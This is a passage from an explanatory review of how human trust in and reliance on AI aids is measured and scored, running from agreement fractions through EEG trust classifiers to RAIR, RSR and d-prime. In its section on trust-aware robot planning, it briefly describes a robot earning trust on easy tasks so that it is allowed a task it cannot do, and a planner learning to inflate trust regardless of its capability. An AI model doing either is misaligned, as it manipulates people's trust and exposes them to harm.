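The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice. The judge-advisor design also gives the switch fraction, which covers only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, and is the share of those in which the person moved to the advice. Two doctors who each read 100 scans could have the same agreement fraction for different reasons:

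| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the aid's | 80 | 60 |
| First answer differed | 20 | 40 |
| Switched to the aid's answer | 5 | 25 |
| Agreement fraction | 85% | 85% |
| Switch fraction | 25% | 62.5% |

Doctor A usually agrees with the aid already and seldom switches to its answer. Doctor B switches in most disagreements. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) also take account of who was right, which neither fraction does.

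Agreement with a machine is easier to interpret when people have no other information. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, had 30 people play quality inspectors in a glass factory. A light marked each glass as good or faulty, and the participant, who could not see the glass, chose whether to pass it or examine it. The screen then showed the glass's true condition, and the participant rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Each person inspected 30 glasses with each of seven systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

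Ratings didn't differ reliably between systems after one glass. By the fifth glass, participants rated the more accurate systems higher, and by the 25th their ratings had settled. People also followed systems more when they rated them higher, and this link grew stronger with experience. When participants gave a rating of 3, they had followed the light 82% of the time in the first five trials and 52% of the time in the last five. At a rating of 7, the figures were 97% and 98%. One explanation is that people who doubt a new machine still follow it while they find out how good it is. An evaluator who watched only the first few decisions would miss most of their doubt.

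Yu and colleagues conclude that trust can be inferred from a series of decisions but not from one. A single match could be luck, and people may act against their own view when a mistake has little consequence, as in the factory, where the $100 reward for each correct decision was imaginary.

Low agreement can also mean that someone is using the machine well. With only two possible answers, a participant who always did the opposite of the 30% system would be right 70% of the time. Her agreement fraction would be zero, even though her every decision depended on the light.

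### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers can measure how far a person moved:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

If a doctor first estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 40%, then sees the aid's estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, the weight is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

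The formula works poorly when the first answer is close to the advice. If she starts at 59 and ends at 62, the weight is 3. If she starts at 60, the same figure as the aid's, the weight is undefined, although the advice may have made her much more confident. Asking for her confidence before and after would detect any such change. If she moves away from the advice, from 40 to 35, the weight is −0.25.

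Researchers often exclude extreme weights or cut them off at 0 and 1, which makes averages steadier but loses information about the people who reacted most oddly. Averages can mislead even without extreme weights. If half the doctors in a group ignore the aid and half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, the same as if every doctor had moved halfway towards the aid's advice, so a report should show the spread as well as the average.

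### Compliance with alarms

An alarm provides information both when it sounds and when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on without checking when it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one used elsewhere in the field. The table gives invented figures for a nurse with a bedside monitor over 500 short periods.

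| | Nurse checks the patient | Nurse does not check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Alarm is silent | 45 | 405 | 450 |

Her compliance is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and her reliance on silence is 405 out of 450, or 90%. A single agreement fraction of 435 out of 500, or 87%, would hide the fact that she ignores two alarms in five.

In Meyer's account, the two responses depend on different kinds of error. After false alarms, the nurse learns that a sounding alarm may mean nothing, so she complies less. After misses, she learns that silence may not mean safety, so she relies on the monitor less and checks more often in quiet periods. Making the monitor more sensitive will cause more false alarms and fewer misses, which could lower her compliance while raising her reliance. However, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both responses, while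 misses seemed to affect only reliance. A nurse who has heard too many false alarms may stop organising her work around the monitor.

### Delegation

People can also show reliance by handing over a whole task. An evaluator can record how often an operator chooses automatic control, how long she leaves it on and when she takes over again. These measures suit machines such as drones and plant controllers, which act continuously rather than offering separate pieces of advice.

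An operator's choice to delegate depends on her view of herself as well as the machine. Yu and colleagues cite Muir's finding that people override a machine when they have more confidence in themselves than trust in it. Two operators who each delegate 70% of the time may therefore have different attitudes. One may think the controller is excellent, while the other thinks it is mediocre but still better than she is. The evaluator should ask each operator how well she expects to do by hand.

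Delegation also removes the comparison that the judge-advisor design provides, because once the controller is running nobody knows what the operator would have done without it. Takeovers give some evidence of trust. An operator who takes over at the first wobble probably trusts the controller less than one who waits, though she may just be less busy or quicker to notice the wobble.

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 101 papers, describes an experiment by Ranasinghe and colleagues in which a robot led blindfolded people along paths by a rigid rein. The researchers modelled each follower's movement as a mass on a damped spring and compared the model's coefficients with questionnaire answers about trust. The idea is that people who don't trust the guide resist the rein instead of moving with it, though a person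 with poor balance might resist too.

### The trust game

Economists use money to measure trust between people. In the trust game, an investor receives, say, $10 and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. If she sends $6, the trustee gets $18. If he returns $9, she ends with $13, and if he returns nothing, she ends with $4. Researchers treat the amount she sends as a measure of her trust, because sending money makes her vulnerable to his choice.

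Even between people, the amount sent reflects more than trust, since a generous investor or one who enjoys gambling may send more without expecting much back. Replacing the trustee with an AI system makes the amount harder to interpret. A human trustee sacrifices money by returning any of the $18. An AI system has no use for the money, so the investor has to guess what its designers programmed it to do, and perhaps who keeps whatever it doesn't return. She may send less because she doesn't want to enrich a technology company, or more because losing to a program feels less like betrayal.

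An experimenter can reduce these problems by stating where the money goes and adding a lottery with the same odds. If people send as much to the lottery as to the AI system, the game has probably measured their willingness to take risks. If they send more to the AI system, something about the system is affecting their choice, but the game alone can't show whether that is trust. The game would also be of little use to a hospital evaluating a diagnostic aid, because returning money has almost nothing to do with finding tumours.

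### Where people look

A doctor who trusts the aid has less reason to check it, so how often she checks may indicate how much she trusts it. Software can count how often she opens the original scan, and an eye tracker can record how often and for how long she looks at the aid's output. Neither method requires interrupting her for a rating.

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments by researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University. They compared how often people looked at an automated monitoring task with how they rated their trust in the automation's performance, process and purpose, the three dimensions defined by Lee and See. People with more trust in its performance looked at the task less often, but the researchers found no such correlation for trust in its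 process or purpose.

That pattern makes sense, because looking at a machine mainly shows whether it is working, not why someone built it. But three experiments can't rule out a weak relationship for the other two dimensions, and the correlation with performance doesn't show which came first. People may look less because they trust the machine, or they may rate it higher because they looked less and missed its errors. Varying the machine's reputation before people start would help separate these explanations. If good reviews reduced checking from the first minute, missed errors could not be the cause of that reduction.

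Gaze also has more causes than most behaviour. A doctor may ignore the aid because she is busy, or stare at it because the print is small. If two designs put the aid's answer in different places, the hospital would struggle to tell whether a difference in gaze came from trust or from layout.

### Brain and skin signals

Researchers have tried to measure the attitude of trust more directly through body signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Galvanic skin response is a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. It tracks arousal and isn't under conscious control. A sensor based on these signals could, in principle, follow trust from second to second and detect distrust that a person hides or hasn't noticed.

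Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, tried to build such a model with usable data from 45 people. Participants imagined driving a car with an obstacle sensor. On each trial, they saw "obstacle detected" or "clear road" on a screen, chose "trust" or "distrust", and then saw whether they had chosen correctly. The sensor was always right in reliable trials and right half the time in faulty ones. The analysis used the first 40 trials, which included one block of each kind, in a different order for each of two groups.

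The classifier took five steps to build:

1. The researchers cut the recordings between each report and response into one-second segments, each overlapping the next by half. This gave about 129 segments per person.
2. They labelled segments from reliable trials "trust" and segments from faulty trials "distrust".
3. They calculated 149 features of each segment. Of these, 147 came from the EEG, such as the average frequency at one electrode or the correlation between two, and two came from the skin.
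4. They used data from 33 participants to choose the 12 most useful features, 11 from the EEG and one from the skin.
5. They trained a separate classifier for each person on four-fifths of that person's segments and tested it on the rest.

Average accuracy was 71% with the shared features. It rose to 79% when the researchers chose features separately for each person, and the classifier then needed only four or five per person. The shared features worked about as well for the 12 people whose data hadn't been used to choose them (73%) as for the other 33 (71%), which suggests that they weren't specific to those 33. Individual results with the shared features varied widely; the classifier was 55% accurate for one participant and nearly 100% for another.

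These figures probably overstate how well the classifiers work. Judging by the published error rates, roughly 56% of segments were labelled "distrust", so a program that always predicted "distrust" would be right about 56% of the time. The test also split segments randomly into training and test sets, although neighbouring segments share half a second of recording. A classifier could therefore do well on a test segment partly because it had trained on half of it.

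Another difficulty is that each participant did all the reliable trials in one block and all the faulty ones in another, so each person's "trust" trials all came early or all came late in the session. Signals can drift during a session as people tire or electrodes dry out. Varying the order between groups doesn't remove this problem, because each classifier was trained on one person's data. A better test would give each participant several blocks of each kind, train the classifier on some, and have it predict the others.

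Akash and colleagues report a margin of error of less than 0.01 percentage points on the average, but they calculated it by reshuffling the same data 10,000 times, so the small margin means only that the reshuffling made little difference. The spread between people implies a margin of three or four points for the average in a wider population.

### What the classifier detects

The classifier's labels recorded whether the obstacle sensor was reliable, so even a perfect score would not show that the classifier had learned to recognise trust. To justify the labels, Akash and colleagues cite an online study with 581 participants, whose average responses showed high trust in reliable trials and low trust in faulty ones. But a particular person's trust at a particular moment may differ from the average. The researchers suggest that one participant, whose data the classifier handled badly, may never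 have decided whether to trust the sensor. If so, some of that participant's labels were wrong, and a classifier that detected trust accurately would also have scored badly on them.

Faulty trials are also harder to predict than reliable ones, and people who trust the sensor in them learn half the time that they were wrong. The classifier may therefore have picked up effort or annoyance rather than trust. Akash and colleagues link the brain regions behind several of their features to anxiety, mental workload and problem difficulty. They also cite an experiment by Khawaji and colleagues in which both trust and mental load affected skin response during text chat.

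Labelling segments by the button people pressed would remove the assumption about reliability. The classifier would then predict a behaviour that the computer already records, so it would be useful only if it worked before the person acted or where there was no button. Finding hidden distrust was part of the reason for using body signals, but the classifier still could not be relied on to do this, because no label in the training data would mark distrust that people hid.

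A more convincing experiment would change participants' trust while keeping the machine's performance the same. Midway through a faulty block, researchers could tell half the participants that an engineer had repaired the obstacle sensor, while it kept failing as before. If the classifier's output rose immediately for that half, it would be responding to something closer to their expectation of how the sensor would perform.

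Later work on the same recordings makes it harder to say which signals matter. Faruqe, Watkins and Medsker (2020), in *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications*, trained a neural network on them and selected ten features. Only three were among the 12 that Akash and colleagues had chosen. Two methods can pick different features from the same data when many features overlap, so neither list has to be wrong, but it would be rash to call any one feature a sign of trust. Two of the ten also used electrodes near the front of the head, which Akash and colleagues had left out because eye movements and blinking contaminated their signals, so the network may have relied partly on eye activity.

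Faruqe and colleagues suggest that call centres could use headsets and wristbands to warn an employee and her supervisor when her trust in the computer drops. On this evidence, either distrust of the computer or a shouting caller might trigger the warning. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, consider such measures unrealistic for actual teamwork.

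### Estimating trust as the machine works

Some robots estimate trust from what people do during the task. Rhim and colleagues criticize most studies of trust in robots for using a single short encounter, which can't show trust growing or fading. Xu and Dudek (2015) designed the OPTIMo model to track trust from moment to moment when a person supervises a robot and can take over.

OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network that treats trust as a hidden quantity. It assigns a probability to each possible level of trust and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. A simplified version with invented numbers has three levels of trust and a drone that patrols a coastline.

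| | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After the drone loses the coastline | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the supervisor takes over | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The first update uses the drone's performance. Trust usually falls after a failure, so the model moves a third of the probability at each level except the lowest to the level below.

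The second update uses the supervisor's behaviour. Suppose she takes over in 60% of such moments when her trust is low, 30% when it is medium and 10% when it is high. The model multiplies the probability of each trust level by its takeover rate, which gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04, then divides by their total of 0.28 so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If she had left the drone alone, the probability of high trust would have risen only from 0.40 to 0.50. Inaction is weaker evidence because people often leave the drone alone even when their trust is not high.

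When the supervisor gives a rating, the model uses that as well, so it can combine occasional questions with continuous observation. It also learns separate settings for each person, since one supervisor may take over at every wobble while another rarely does. To learn these settings, OPTIMo needs each supervisor's ratings from earlier sessions, so it has the weaknesses of self-report, and if a supervisor tends to overstate her trust, it will learn to predict the overstated ratings.

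Takeovers can also have causes other than distrust, such as a change of destination. The model can allow for causes that it has as inputs, but not for others, such as a supervisor's boredom.

A judge-advisor sequence can provide the evidence instead. Vinanzi and colleagues describe a model by Xu and Howard in which a person acts, a robot makes a recommendation, and the person then makes the final decision. From a series of these trials, the model infers the person's trust, which can't be observed directly.

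### Planning with the estimate

A robot can use its estimate of a person's trust to choose what to do next. In *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) did this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. For each possible action, the robot considers the immediate reward and how the action is likely to change trust, which affects what the person will let it do later.

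The method was tested on clearing a table, with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot. The table held plastic bottles, a can and a wine glass. Moving the glass earned the most, so a robot that ignored trust reached for it first, and people whose trust was low stopped it. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and tried to move the glass once its estimate of trust was high enough.

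A made-up example shows why the order matters. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each of three bottles it moves and 3 points for moving the glass. People always let it move the bottles. They let it move the glass 40% of the time at the start, but 80% of the time after it has moved the bottles. The robot therefore earns an average of 1.2 points from the glass if it tries the glass first and 2.4 if it tries it last, which raises the expected total from 4.2 to 5.4.

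This plan is good if the robot can handle a wine glass. The bottles don't break, so they give the person little evidence about that. In Lee and See's terms, the robot benefits from low functional specificity, because trust earned on an easy job carries over to a hard one. A clumsy robot could use the same plan to gain enough trust to be allowed to move the glass, and then break it. Vinanzi and colleagues cite later work by Chen and colleagues in which higher trust could reduce performance when the robot made mistakes. A planner therefore needs an accurate estimate of the robot's ability as well as an estimate of trust. Evaluators should score the planner on the results of the task, since a planner rewarded for raising trust will learn to raise it whether or not the robot is capable.

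### When the machine assesses the person

The same methods can also measure a machine's trust in a person. This artificial trust is the machine's estimate of whether it can rely on the person for a task. Centeio Jorge and colleagues divide it into beliefs about the person's competence and willingness. The machine can't observe either, so it has to infer both from cues such as past performance. Which qualities matter depends on the job. Ability may be enough on an assembly line, while a rescue team may also need integrity, because its members make moral decisions.

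What the machine should do depends on the situation as well as the estimate. A rescue robot might let a person carry a victim when there is no time for a better option, but it would choose someone else if it could wait.

In practice, most estimates are simpler than this theory. Vinanzi and colleagues found 40 studies in which robots assessed people, and 17 of them used the person's task performance as an input. Only a few used other behaviour. A typical model is a weighted sum. For example, a robot might add 0.7 times its old estimate to 0.3 times the worker's latest success rate. If the old estimate was 0.8 and the worker fitted five of the last ten parts correctly, the new estimate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

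The sum does not account for why she failed, so her score falls as much if the robot handed her the parts at an awkward angle as if she had been careless. Success rates are also a poor measure of willingness, since a reluctant expert may outperform a keen beginner.

There is little evidence that such estimates are accurate. Centeio Jorge and colleagues list several ways to compute a person's qualities from cues and say that nobody had successfully tested them with people for this purpose. Of the 101 papers that Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed on models of trust in both directions, 55 used only simulations. About a quarter used the trust value from their own model as a measure of success, mostly where the robot was assessing someone else. That can show how the estimate changes but not whether it is right. Many others compared a team's performance with and without the model, which is more useful,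 though a team could improve because the robot became more cautious with everyone. A direct test would compare the robot's predictions of how each person will do on new tasks with the results. Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-Machine Trust in Emerging Human-Machine Relationships*, also describe measures of machines' trust in people as underdeveloped.

Philosophers who deny that people can trust machines will object even more strongly to the idea that machines can trust people. Xie and Zhou concede that nobody can yet determine whether an AI system truly trusts anyone, but point out that it can still assess a person and act on the result. The word "trust" matters little to an evaluator. "Estimated reliability" would describe the same assessment and make it easier to ask how often the estimate is wrong.

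A machine's assessment of people raises ethical objections whether or not we call it trust. Vinanzi and colleagues ask whether a car that detects signs of impaired driving should be allowed to cut off manual control. Doing so could save lives, but it has the same base-rate problem as alarms: if few drivers are impaired, many of those the car overrides could be sober. The estimate may also be biased against some groups, and collecting the data for it means monitoring people, perhaps without their knowledge. Vinanzi and colleagues want people to know when a machine is assessing them and to be able to contest the result. They also suggest involving users in deciding which errors should count. Xie and Zhou argue that people who sense that a machine doesn't trust them come to doubt it and depend on it less.

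A machine's low estimate of someone's reliability can also prevent it from getting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Vinanzi and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone set a table, learns that she often drops dishes, and offers to carry them while she fetches the cutlery. This may prevent some breakages, but if she never carries another dish, the robot can't find out whether she has improved or whether she dropped the earlier ones because they were wet. To find out, it would have to let her carry a dish occasionally, preferably an inexpensive one.

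## Scoring whether reliance is appropriate

A doctor who changes her reading of a scan to match a diagnostic aid's advice has relied on the aid, but she may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. To score whether her reliance was appropriate, an evaluator needs the correct answer for each scan and, ideally, the answer she gave before she saw the advice. Researchers disagree about which cases to count and what to call them.

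### Eight combinations and three sets of names

In a judge-advisor design, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares the labels that three schools of thought give these combinations.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
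|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
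| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final answer, so an evaluator can use them without recording a first answer. In the earlier invented case, doctors accepted 56 of the aid's 80 errors, a traditional over-reliance rate of 70%. But the doctors might have misread some of those 56 scans without the aid.

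Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view to remove this ambiguity. They argue that it matters ethically whether the AI talked someone out of a right answer or she never had one. Their two scores cover only cases where exactly one of the two was right at the start:

*RAIR = cases where a wrong first answer changes to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice*

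*RSR = cases where a right first answer survives wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice*

Schemmer and colleagues left out the four combinations in which the person and the AI agree, for two reasons. If a doctor gives the same answer as the aid both before and after seeing its advice, nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on. If she ends with an answer that neither she nor the aid gave at first, the researchers doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

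These exclusions mean that RAIR and RSR can miss harm caused by agreement between doctor and aid. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research indicating that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A doctor who would have looked again at a difficult scan may not do so if the aid agrees with her wrong diagnosis, and neither score would count this. An evaluator could look for this effect by asking a second group of doctors to review their first answers without any advice. The scores also miss some disagreements, because with five possible diagnoses the doctor and the aid can choose different wrong ones, and neither score counts a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another.

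*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance view to measure how far an AI system sways people's decisions, for better or worse. This view keeps all eight combinations, but its terms can confuse readers. "Over-reliance" here means giving up one's own answer for the machine's, even when the machine is right, so a doctor who corrects a mistake thanks to the aid shows "beneficial over-reliance".

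### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did rather than what they said. They kept 22 studies out of 729 search results. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
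| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 5 |

No measure appears in all 22 studies, and the most common one, final accuracy, does not show how people used the advice. More studies looked for over-reliance than for under-reliance, so a reader of this literature could conclude that people mainly err by deferring too much. Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI.

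Raees and Papangelis want researchers to settle on standard metrics, but their own review shows how hard that is, because it measures traditional over-reliance in two different ways. Their comparison of the three views counts every acceptance of wrong advice. The formula in their appendix counts only the cases where people changed a right first answer to a wrong one, as a share of all initial disagreements. Two studies could both follow the review and report quite different numbers for the same behaviour.

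### Two groups with the same accuracy

An invented example illustrates how much the choice of score matters. Two groups of doctors answer the same 200 yes-or-no cases, see an AI's advice and answer again. Both groups give the same first answers, and neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Before the advice | Cases | Group A right at the end | Group B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
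| Both right | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Only the AI right | 45 | 36 | 27 |
| Only the person right | 25 | 10 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 161 | 161 |

Alone, the doctors would be right in 140 cases and the AI in 160. A doctor who always knew when to believe the AI would be right in 185. Both groups have the same accuracy overall, with 161 cases right (80.5%), and the same accuracy when doctor and AI disagree, with 46 of those 70 cases right.

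They reached that total in different ways. Group A corrected more of its own mistakes than Group B did, but also adopted more of the AI's. It switched to the AI's answer in 36 of the 45 cases where only the AI was right, a RAIR of 0.80, and kept its own answer in only 10 of the 25 where only the AI was wrong, an RSR of 0.40. Group B's RAIR was 0.60 and its RSR was 0.76.

"Over-reliance" has at least three definitions, which give different values for the same group. By the traditional definition, group A accepted 30 of the AI's 40 wrong answers (75%) and group B accepted 21 (52.5%). If the evaluator leaves out the 15 cases where the person's initial answer was also wrong, the rates are 15 of 25 (60%) and 6 of 25 (24%). By the appendix formula, they are 15 of 70 (21%) and 6 of 70 (9%). Group B does better on all three, but anyone comparing group A's 21% in one paper with group B's 52.5% in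 another would conclude the opposite.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, object that RAIR and RSR are imprecise because each is a share of a small subset of cases. In the example, group A's RSR rests on 25 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.59, while the interval for the group's final accuracy runs from about 75% to 85%. The subset also differs from person to person. An expert working alone makes few mistakes, usually on hard cases, so her RAIR and a novice's are measured on different kinds of cases. Campagner and colleagues also object that the combined score can only be 0 or 1. That seems to be a misreading, because Schemmer and colleagues define the score as the pair of RAIR and RSR values, with a 1 on both as an ideal they do not expect anyone to reach.

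The dominance view has two alternative measures, both based on changes of mind. Dominance strength is the share of all cases in which the person changed her answer after the advice, here 25.5% for group A and 16.5% for group B. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by the total number of changes. It is (36 − 15) ÷ 51, or 0.41, for group A and (27 − 6) ÷ 33, or 0.64, for group B. So group A changed answers more often after the AI's advice, but a larger share of group B's changes were improvements.

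### Telling cases apart and being willing to switch

Neither group in the example is better on both RAIR and RSR. Group A may be more willing to switch, or it may be worse at telling right advice from wrong. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise.

Suppose that whenever a doctor disagrees with the advice, she judges how plausible it is. Her judgments vary from case to case, but on average she finds right advice more plausible than wrong advice. The size of that average difference is her discrimination. She switches to the advice whenever its plausibility passes some threshold, so her willingness to switch depends on where she sets the threshold. If she lowers it, her RAIR rises and her RSR falls, although she has become no better at spotting errors.

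The usual measure of discrimination is *d′*, pronounced "d-prime":

*d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)*

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. A *d′* of 0 means a person switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the advice is right (RAIR) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Switches when the advice is wrong (1 − RSR) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
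| *z* of each | 0.84 and 0.25 | 0.25 and −0.71 |
| *d′* | 0.59 | 0.96 |

Group B discriminates better but is too reluctant to switch, given that the AI is right in 45 of the 70 disagreements. With the ideal threshold, group B would get about 165 cases right. Group A has almost nothing to gain from a new threshold, since its best possible total is about 162. Group B would therefore benefit from learning how good the AI is, while group A needs better ways to recognise the AI's errors.

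These calculations assume that impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. With 200 cases per group, the gap of 0.37 between the two values of *d′* has a standard error of about 0.47, so it could easily be chance. An evaluator would need more than six times as many cases to be reasonably sure the gap is real. Pooling answers from people with different thresholds tends to make *d′* too low, so it is better to calculate it separately for each person when each has answered enough cases.

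The same calculation changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. In it, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After each first answer, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their own. Half the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose eight reviews it classified correctly and eight it got wrong, so that there would be enough wrong advice to study.

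| | RAIR | RSR | *d′* from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 0.04 |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 0.23 |

People without explanations kept their first answers almost as often when the advice was right (70.4%) as when it was wrong (the RSR of 71.9%). They seem to have been stubborn, although Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

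The researchers also argue that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would have lowered RSR significantly. RSR did fall by 2.4 points, and the drop may be real even though it wasn't statistically significant. A more direct test is whether explanations widened the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. The gap grew from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points, an increase of about 7 points with a standard error of roughly 6. The explanations may have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

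*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the higher score to mean that people were better at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between the two.

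A score can rise in this way whenever the AI is right in most disagreements. In the 200-case example, a doctor who switched at random would gain two right answers for every seven extra switches. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues examine this relationship in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. When accuracy improves, an evaluator should therefore check whether people got better at choosing when to switch or only switched more often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed important features, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Both changes would also occur if the examples only made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer.

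### Dividing the loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo, Wu and colleagues, separates the same two faults in units that a hospital can use directly. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, then measures how much the person loses by following it at the wrong rate and how much by following it in the wrong cases.

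The method compares the actual result with two others. One is the result that an ideal decision-maker would achieve. The other is the best result possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does but chooses the cases well. In the 200-case example, with perfect knowledge as the ideal, the sums are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal result (45 switches) | 185 | 185 |
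| Switches actually made | 51 | 33 |
| Best result with that many switches | 179 | 173 |
| Actual result | 161 | 161 |
| Loss from the wrong rate | 6 | 12 |
| Loss from the wrong cases | 18 | 12 |

Group A switches at nearly the right rate, and it loses three times as much from switching in the wrong cases as from switching at the wrong rate. Group B loses equally from both. Unlike *d′*, these losses can be calculated without assuming normal distributions, and the evaluator can measure them in money or years of life instead of right answers.

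Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance because it covers adopting right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. The criticism holds if a study reports only how often people follow advice. It is weaker against the framework as a whole, because accepting wrong advice adds to the second loss.

Choosing the ideal is a harder problem. Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same, usually imperfect, information. Suppose 40 of the 70 disagreements involve blurred scans, where the AI is right in 35, and 30 involve clear scans, where the doctor is right in 20. If doctors can see the blur but have no other clue, the best policy is to follow the AI on blurred scans and keep their own answers on clear ones. That gives 115 + 35 + 20, or 170 right. Both groups then fall short by 9 cases instead of 24, because even the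 best policy would get the other 15 wrong. With real scans, the evaluator can't list every clue a radiologist might notice, so the ideal is an estimate too.

### Judging by the outcome or by what the person could know

A doctor has used the aid on hundreds of scans from the fixed scanner, where it is right 96% of the time. A new scan looks ordinary, she is unsure of her own reading, and she follows the aid, which turns out to be wrong. Whether she over-relied depends on how reliance is graded, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) distinguishes two ways. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice was right, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if following the advice was the better bet given what the person could know beforehand.

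RAIR, RSR and the traditional measures all score reliance by whether the final decision was correct. By that standard the doctor made a mistake, although any sensible colleague would have done the same. A doctor who tossed a coin and happened to reject the incorrect advice would count as relying appropriately.

Evaluators have good reasons to grade outcomes anyway. They need only the correct answers, luck tends to average out over many cases, and the patient suffers the same harm however reasonable the decision was. Grading strategy requires a judgement about what the doctor could have known, and a vendor could exploit that judgement. If the screen doesn't show that a scan came from the unreliable portable scanner, the doctor's strategy of following the aid is reasonable, but the design is still dangerous. The hospital should use outcomes to decide whether the doctor and the aid are safe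 together, and look at the doctor's strategy to work out which of the doctor or the display needs to change.

The highest score a person can reach also depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no visible pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, the sensible policy is to always follow its advice if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never to follow it if it is less accurate. A person who always followed a more accurate AI would have an RSR of zero, even though there was nothing wrong with their strategy.

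Schemmer and colleagues' own criterion has a similar difficulty. They call reliance appropriate when the pair performs better than either the person or the AI alone. They also mention a case from earlier research in which automation is 99% reliable, the person is 50% reliable, and always relying on the automation is appropriate. But someone who always relied on it would only match its 99%, and so would fail their criterion. In the 200-case example, both groups pass by a single case, 161 to 160.

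Fok and Weld mainly argue that explanations help only when they let a person verify the advice. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but highlighted words in a hotel review don't show whether its writer stayed at the hotel. If they are right, *d′* may have been low in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment because the task gave participants little to check.

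### When one error is worse than another

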